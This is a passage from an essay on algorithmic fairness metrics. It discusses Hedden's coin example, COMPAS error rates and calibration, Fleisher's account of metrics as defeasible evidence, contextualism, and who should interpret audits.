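| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
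| Base rate of heads | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |

The system ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50/50 and so harder to predict. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, all except calibration. The two rooms have equal base rates, so a fair system can violate these criteria for reasons other than unequal base rates.

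One objection is that coin predictions don't affect anyone. Hedden answers that the example could include prizes and penalties without becoming unfair. Viganò and colleagues object that fairness metrics apply to systems that judge one person by data about others, whereas each label describes the person's own coin. Fleisher responds by changing the case so that the coins come from factory runs, each label is based on how earlier coins from the same run landed, and the predictions decide who gets a scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The false positive rates can still differ without giving anyone grounds for complaint.

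Hedden acknowledges that the example has limits. Room membership isn't tied to a history of oppression and doesn't affect anyone's coin, while race affects both how people live and what data a system has about them. The example shows that unequal false positive rates don't always mean unfairness, but it doesn't show that the gap in Broward County was harmless.

Equal rates don't guarantee fairness either. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using them to measure fairness. Fleisher discusses Long's point that a system can reach equality by making some people worse off. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS would have had equal false positive rates if it had wrongly flagged about 318 more white defendants, which would have left no Black defendant better off.

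Whether a false positive harms someone depends on what happens to them as a result. Fleisher borrows a case from the philosopher Castro in which a court offers free anger management counselling to defendants whom a system flags as having a high risk of violence. The false positive rate is higher for men than for women, but the men wrongly flagged get free counselling, and the policy protects potential victims.

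### Is calibration different?

Calibration by group passes the coin test, but Hedden doesn't treat that as an argument for it. He argues instead that without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different things for different groups, which seems to him to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

A medical example in *Designing equitable algorithms* supports Fleisher. A diabetes risk model misjudges the risk for some groups because it leaves out race and ethnicity. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening expected to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have a screening expected to do them more harm than good.

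Fleisher still denies that fairness always requires calibration. He imagines a city deciding which houses need treatment for lead paint, where Black homeowners are more likely than white homeowners to have lead in their homes. Treatment is cheap compared with the harm of poisoning a child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Among houses that score 10, those with Black owners are then more likely to contain lead than those with white owners, which violates calibration. But every house gets treated, so no one has a reasonable complaint.

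Hedden distinguishes predictions from the decisions people base on them, which gives him a possible reply. The 10 looks more like a decision to treat every house than an estimate of risk. The city could publish calibrated estimates and still treat every house, and the 10 would mislead a homeowner who took it as an estimate. Fleisher's case works against calibration as a requirement on every system that gives scores, including scores that are really recommendations. It is less effective against Hedden's narrower claim about predictions, which he qualifies with "perhaps".

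Calibration is not enough for fairness, as a redlining case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva shows. Redlining means using neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race when refusing loans. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in one postcode and 30% in a poorer one, and Black and white borrowers default at the same rate within each. A bank scores applicants by postcode alone because most Black applicants live in the poorer one. Its scores are calibrated by race, but a Black applicant there with a steady income and no debts gets the same score as the riskiest borrower in that postcode. Hedden can accept that this is unfair, since he thinks fairness may also forbid using stand-ins for race.

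### Attempts to repair individual fairness

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, tries to keep the idea that similar people should be treated similarly without using a similarity metric for individuals. One way to build such a metric is to have a machine-learning program find the features that best predict the outcome. Eva objects that someone would have to check that program for fairness too, and checking it with individual fairness would require another metric. Equally accurate programs may also rely on different features, with no principled way to choose between them.

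Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The gap in scores can therefore be no larger than the gap in base rates, a limit that has the same form as Dwork's condition. The gap in scores can also be no smaller, which Dwork's condition doesn't require. Eva says it would be unfair to predict that women reoffend about as often as men if women actually reoffend much less.

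This avoids the similarity metric, but it can't detect when a system swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, because the group's average stays the same. Eva replies that other group metrics would detect many such swaps, and that a single swap needn't be unfair to the group. But the strong applicant still has the kind of complaint that individual fairness was meant to recognize. Using base rates also involves moral judgment. On ProPublica's figures, base rate tracking would require a gap of about 12 percentage points between Black and white defendants' average scores, and whether that is fair depends partly on whether police arrested people fairly.

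Base rate tracking doesn't end the conflict between metrics either. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that it is weaker than calibration but, outside trivial cases, still rules out having both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Base rate tracking can also miss redlining. If the bank's scores match the real default rates in each postcode, each group's average score will equal its base rate, and the bank will pass.

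Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that a test of individual fairness should rest on comparisons between individuals, and that any failure should produce finite evidence, which could be as simple as a pair of applicants. They also want unfairness to have a direction, for example by ordering decisions from worse to better. Dwork's condition has no direction, so if scores of .9 and .7 are too far apart to satisfy it, it doesn't identify which applicant has grounds to complain. The new framework would give a wronged person specific evidence to show a court, and it lets developers compare systems that are all unfair to some degree. But a test based on comparisons would apparently still miss the college that rejects everyone, because no applicant there was treated better than any other.

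### Using the metrics together

Fleisher thinks fairness often does require treating similar people similarly, and that clear violations of individual fairness are a warning sign. He recommends that developers use individual and group metrics together as standard practice, because each can catch problems the other misses. Group statistics may expose a bias that entered a similarity metric through the people who judged similarity, and individual fairness can catch a college that fills its quota of Black students at random.

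Binns also supports using individual and group metrics together, and argues that they don't conflict in principle. The choice of either kind depends on why we think the groups differ. Suppose a college believes that disadvantage costs applicants from one group an average of 100 SAT points. It can build that into its similarity metric, so that 1500 from this group counts as similar to 1600 from another, or it can require equal admission rates. If it believes instead that the gap reflects free choices, it can compare raw scores or use calibration. The apparent conflict arises when people pair an individual metric based on one belief with a group metric based on the other.

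Binns also doubts that individual fairness is as individual as its name suggests. Once a designer has chosen the features, two people with the same recorded features get the same result, however different their circumstances, so using the metric still involves generalizing about groups, though smaller ones.

Binns explains the COMPAS dispute in the same way. People who favor equal false positive rates believe there is structural bias, while people who favor calibration believe the differences between groups are benign. If a court settled which belief is right, it would have a reason to prefer one metric, but its risk score would probably still fail the other.

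## Fairness metrics as evidence, and who must interpret them

On Fleisher's evidence account, a fairness metric can be useful without defining fairness. Failing a metric can be evidence that a system is unfair, and passing can be evidence that it is fair. This evidence is defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel or outweigh it. Fleisher compares it to fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are evidence against a suspect even though murderers can wear gloves and thieves can use an innocent person's gun. Whether a metric's result is evidence at all, and how strong it is, depends on how people use the system and what its evaluators already know.

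In Fleisher's procedure for using the metrics, an auditor determines which moral principles apply, establishes the relevant social facts, and predicts what a fair system's outputs would look like. The auditor then compares this prediction with the real outputs. If they don't match, either the auditor has misunderstood the social facts or the system is violating the principles.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe an investigation that fits this pattern. Some US healthcare providers use a model to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Because Black Americans have worse health on average, a fair model might have selected proportionally more of them. The researchers then found that the model used the cost of a patient's care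 as a stand-in for need. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. The 18% figure didn't prove that the model was unfair, but it was a good reason to investigate.

### The same gap in two settings

Fleisher assumes that how strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends on how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration.

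Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a pretrial risk score is unfair. She then finds that its false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. She estimates that an unfair score would have a 60% chance of showing a gap this large and a fair one only a 5% chance. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities,

Pr(unfair | gap) = (0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.92.

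Suppose she finds the same gap in a credit score that borrowers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. Default rates differ between the groups, and she expects a fair score of this kind to be calibrated, so a gap is likely whether or not the score is fair. If she puts the chance of a gap at 90% either way, her probability that the score is unfair stays at 50%.

Passing a fairness metric and failing it can provide evidence of different strength. If the pretrial score had shown no such gap, the auditor's estimate of the probability that the score was unfair would have dropped from 50% to about 30%, a smaller change than the rise to 92%.

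### Why the COMPAS gap might count

Fleisher uses the credit score as an example of an undercutting defeater, which is information that stops a piece of evidence from supporting a conclusion. In his analogy, learning that a can of paint isn't crimson makes it slightly less likely to be red, but this no longer matters once you learn that the paint is scarlet. Similarly, an auditor who knows that default rates differ and that a fair score should be calibrated has no reason to treat the gap in false positive rates as a sign of unfairness.

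A rebutting defeater outweighs the original evidence, though that evidence still supports its conclusion. Lisa's coat on the rack suggests that she is in the office, but a trustworthy colleague's report that she is out today is stronger evidence that she is not. Fleisher thinks the same is true of the evidence about COMPAS. Its calibration is some evidence that it is fair, but the gap in false positive rates outweighs this because it concerns who is imprisoned unnecessarily.

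In this argument, Fleisher conflates the importance of a moral concern with the strength of a piece of evidence. The colleague's report is stronger evidence than the coat because it is more reliable, and it would be even if Lisa's whereabouts mattered little. To show that the COMPAS gap is strong evidence, Fleisher also needs to show that a fair system would be unlikely to produce it.

That is hard to show because COMPAS resembles the credit score. Base rates differ between the groups and the score is roughly calibrated, so an auditor should expect a gap. Fleisher replies that the difference in base rates is itself evidence of injustice. Black people are not inherently more criminal, so he attributes their higher rate of rearrest to oppressive social structures, probably including unequal economic opportunities and biased arrests. Drawing on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, he argues that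 a score compounds this injustice when it turns the difference into more false positives.

The reply works if the auditor is judging the whole practice of detaining people on the basis of these scores. It works less well if she wants to know whether the score adds any unfairness of its own, since almost any calibrated score would show a gap given these base rates. Fleisher thinks separating the two questions is a mistake, because whether a system is unfair depends on the society around it. But default rates can also reflect past injustice, so by the same reasoning the gap in the credit score might count as evidence after all. The best way to distinguish the cases is probably by what people do with the scores, since a borrower uses the credit score to make her own decision, while a court can use a risk score to jail someone.

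Fleisher adds that in a just society a fair risk score would satisfy both metrics. This claim is too strong. Equal base rates would make it possible to satisfy both, but Hedden's coin example shows that a fair system's false positive rates can differ even when base rates are equal.

Jacobs and Wallach question the base rates themselves, because COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest. The data therefore include false arrests and leave out crimes that never led to an arrest. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than behaviour. Comparing COMPAS with other risk scores might not reveal this, because scores that also rely on arrests would tend to agree with it.

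### News management

Even when a gap is good evidence of unfairness, closing it may not make anything fairer. Fleisher calls this news management, a term from the philosopher David Lewis, and illustrates it with a joke from Terry Pratchett's novel *Men at Arms*. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, and Pratchett's "retrophrenologists" try to improve character by hitting people on the head with a hammer. Raising white defendants' COMPAS scores until the error rates matched would be a similar mistake, because it would do nothing for Black defendants.

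Developers can make this mistake without intending to when they use a metric as a training constraint. Training normally looks for the settings that minimize a system's errors. A constraint adds a condition:

minimize L(θ) subject to |FPR₁(θ) − FPR₀(θ)| ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the system's adjustable settings, L measures its errors, FPR₁ and FPR₀ are the two groups' false positive rates, and ε is the largest gap the developers will accept. The system can meet this condition by making fewer mistakes about one group or more mistakes about the other.

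The evidence account also implies that passing a metric is not much evidence of fairness once developers have trained a system to pass it, because such a system will probably pass whether or not it is fair. Fleisher doesn't spell this out, but he cites a related case. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, could hide the bias without removing it.

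Fleisher thinks a fairness constraint can help when the bias comes from the training data and the main harm is a new one caused by the system. The diabetes model that misjudged some groups' risk seems to be such a case. Calibrating it for each group would correct the estimates that decide who gets a screening, so patients would benefit directly. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, warn that constraints that leave the source of a problem, such as a biased sample, in place may fail or even hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

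### Contextualism

The main rival to the evidence account is contextualism, which holds that different metrics capture different kinds of fairness and that each is necessary for fairness in the right context. For example, fairness might require equal false positive rates in pretrial detention and calibration in lending. Contextualists can accept that the metrics conflict, because no single context has to require all of them.

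Fleisher considers a version by Michele Loi and colleagues (2019) one of the most plausible. Their principle is that equally deserving people should have equal chances of an advantage, whatever group they belong to. "Deserving" covers need, effort or anything else that justifies treating people differently. In their main example, a school gives cash to students a system predicts will otherwise drop out. Loi and colleagues argue that fairness here requires equal error rates for Black and white students.

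One of Fleisher's objections is that contextualists posit multiple kinds of fairness just to rescue the metrics, without independent moral reasons. He concedes that this objection is weaker against Loi and colleagues, who start from a single principle.

His more serious objection is that counterexamples arise even within a single context. Suppose the school gives extra help to Black students to redress past wrongs. More Black students who would have stayed in school anyway will then receive money, which raises their false positive rate. Fleisher considers this fair. An auditor who didn't know the school's aim would still be right to treat the gap in false positive rates as a warning, but learning the aim would defeat that evidence.

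A contextualist could answer that the school's aim changes the context. Loi and colleagues hold that the context depends partly on what justifies giving someone the money, and that now seems to include redress as well as need. Fleisher says he has kept the justification the same and that drawing finer distinctions between contexts would be ad hoc. But if redress isn't part of the justification, it is hard to see why the unequal error rates are fair.

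Fleisher also suggests a counterexample in which the school gives cash to every student, but it fails because the error rates are the same in both groups. Every student who would have stayed in school anyway receives money, so the false positive rate is 100%. No student who needs the money misses out, so the false negative rate is 0%.

Fleisher has a better argument, mainly against the view that satisfying a metric contributes to fairness without being necessary for it. The same pattern of outcomes can result from historical oppression, negligence or deliberate discrimination. These processes explain what is wrong with a biased system, and the statistics are at most signs of them. He thinks this also counts against contextualism.

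Auditors can learn from both views. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, which defends a form of pluralism about fairness measures, describes cases where particular measures go wrong. For example, requiring equal false positive and false negative rates can miss unfairness when race or gender has affected people's qualifications. A defender of the evidence account could accept this and conclude that equal error rates are little evidence of fairness in such cases.

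### When auditors disagree about fairness

Fleisher's procedure starts with moral principles, and auditors may not agree on those. Two auditors could both follow the procedure correctly and still disagree about what the same COMPAS figures show. One thinks people who won't be rearrested should face the same risk of a high score whatever their race, so she treats a racial gap in that risk as strong evidence of unfairness. The other thinks a score should mean the same thing for everyone. He expects such a gap wherever base rates differ, so he gives it no weight.

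Fleisher counts it as an advantage that his account is compatible with many theories of fairness. For example, an auditor could combine it with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that principles for treating people must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, or with a theory based on equal opportunity. The drawback is that the account can't settle disputes between auditors who hold different theories.

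It can still make the dispute more productive. If both auditors state what they expect before they see the results, neither can easily switch to whichever metric gives a convenient answer. They may also find facts that matter to both. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the first auditor has reason to distrust the false positive rates, and the second has reason to doubt that a score of 7 indicates the same risk of crime for Black and white defendants, even if it indicates the same risk of arrest.

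Jacobs and Wallach would expect disagreements like this one, because they describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about values, and the mathematics hid this from the people the decision would affect most. They want researchers to say which understanding of fairness a metric is supposed to measure, and then test how well it does so. The tests check whether the metric leaves out something important, whether it agrees with other measures, and what happens when people act on the results.

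Fleisher considers this approach complementary to his own, since measurements are a kind of evidence. But he is tempted by the idea that "fair" has a single ordinary meaning, which Jacobs and Wallach would probably reject. Their approach would let the two auditors agree that COMPAS does badly on one understanding of fairness and well on another, and then argue about which understanding should govern detention. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise evaluates metrics by asking what ideal of fairness each presupposes.

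Other researchers have since applied Jacobs and Wallach's approach to AI evaluation more broadly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses it to assess language models that act as judges, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) draws on it to critique tests for AI agents.

### Scores and what courts do with them

Narayanan's suggestion that algorithmic fairness is a category error had a precedent. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as courts and workplaces, not to the technical tools inside them. For example, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a statistic about outcomes alone can't distinguish the two cases.

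Fleisher agrees that fairness depends on the surrounding social system, so Selbst and colleagues could accept the basic idea of the evidence account. They would find it harder to accept how he applies it to COMPAS. He infers from the false positive rates that courts detain a greater percentage of Black defendants who don't pose a high risk. But ProPublica's rates describe how COMPAS scored defendants, not what judges decided. As Selbst and colleagues point out, judges may follow a score, ignore it or depart from it in biased ways.

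Narayanan cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson that shows how much this can matter. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. An auditor who looked only at the score's error rates would have missed this difference.

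Narayanan largely agrees with Fleisher about what the metrics are for. In a textbook he wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, he called them "at best diagnostics" that might reveal discrimination in the wider system. But he says developers should never treat metrics as constraints to satisfy, whereas Fleisher allows some exceptions.

More broadly, Narayanan objects that the metrics focus attention on comparisons between groups. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial gap, people would still need to ask whether the state may detain someone for a crime they might commit. Similarly, he says vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product works. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised its score a lot.

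The hiring example is compatible with treating fairness metrics as evidence. A tool that scored applicants at random would have roughly equal error rates for any two large groups, so equal error rates are poor evidence that a tool treats applicants well. But auditors would have to ask on their own whether the tool should have any role in hiring, because the metrics don't prompt that question.

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that predictive models themselves can be just or unjust, not only the wider system. They hold that the norms of justice for models are separate from those for the decisions people make with them, and that engineers are responsible for meeting the norms for models. Fleisher's account is compatible with such a distinction, although he thinks the effect on justice more broadly matters most.

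Narayanan would also object to experts choosing the moral principles by themselves. A 2016 investigation looked at the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that the share of white residents who lived in them was more than double the share of Black residents who did. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan argues that how much of this disparity Amazon should correct is a matter for democratic politics, and that scholars should try to change public opinion instead of settling the question themselves.

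### Whose judgment counts

Fazelpour and Fleisher partly answer the question of who should interpret the evidence. They discuss tasks such as labelling data, looking for dangerous flaws in AI systems and writing rules for their behaviour. Developers often ask people to do this work separately and then combine their answers by majority vote or averaging. Fazelpour and Fleisher object that this can throw away the most informed answers. For example, one evaluator might notice a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with a system's output. If nobody else sees the risk, a majority vote will make her discovery look like an error.

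Fazelpour and Fleisher also draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people in marginalized groups can come to understand some aspects of society better than others do. People achieve a standpoint by working with others to understand and resist a form of oppression, not just by belonging to a group, and outsiders can sometimes achieve it too. Simply adding Black annotators to a hate-speech project may therefore not supply the missing knowledge, and may make developers wrongly confident that it has. They recommend working with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups.

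They don't apply these ideas to fairness metrics, but the ideas fit the evidence account well. An audit of COMPAS might include statisticians and local organizers who know how police treat different neighbourhoods. The organizers' knowledge bears directly on what the arrest figures mean, even if the statisticians could easily outvote them. Fazelpour and Fleisher would want the two groups to explain their reasons to each other, as well as give their verdicts.

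Disagreement can also be evidence about how reliable people's reasoning is, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. Suppose our auditor learns that well-informed colleagues think a fair pretrial score would have a 30% chance of showing the gap, not 5% as she assumed. If she adopted their figure, her probability that the score is unfair would drop from 92% to 67%. Even if she kept her own figure, she would have a reason to be less confident in it.

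It is less clear how much this helps with disagreements about values. Knowing how detention affects a community doesn't settle how to weigh a defendant's freedom against public safety. Fazelpour and Fleisher focus on how disagreement improves knowledge and mostly leave its political value to others, so they don't answer Narayanan's demand for democratic decisions. An audit's organizers also have to choose which advocacy groups to invite, which could affect the result. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers can become "accidental kingmakers" by favouring groups that already have access to them.

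Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend documenting who took part, how they worked together and where they disagreed. A court that received only the 92% estimate would not know how much that figure depended on one auditor's assumption about fair systems. If the report also included the 67% estimate and the reasons for each, the judge or a defendant's lawyer could challenge that assumption.
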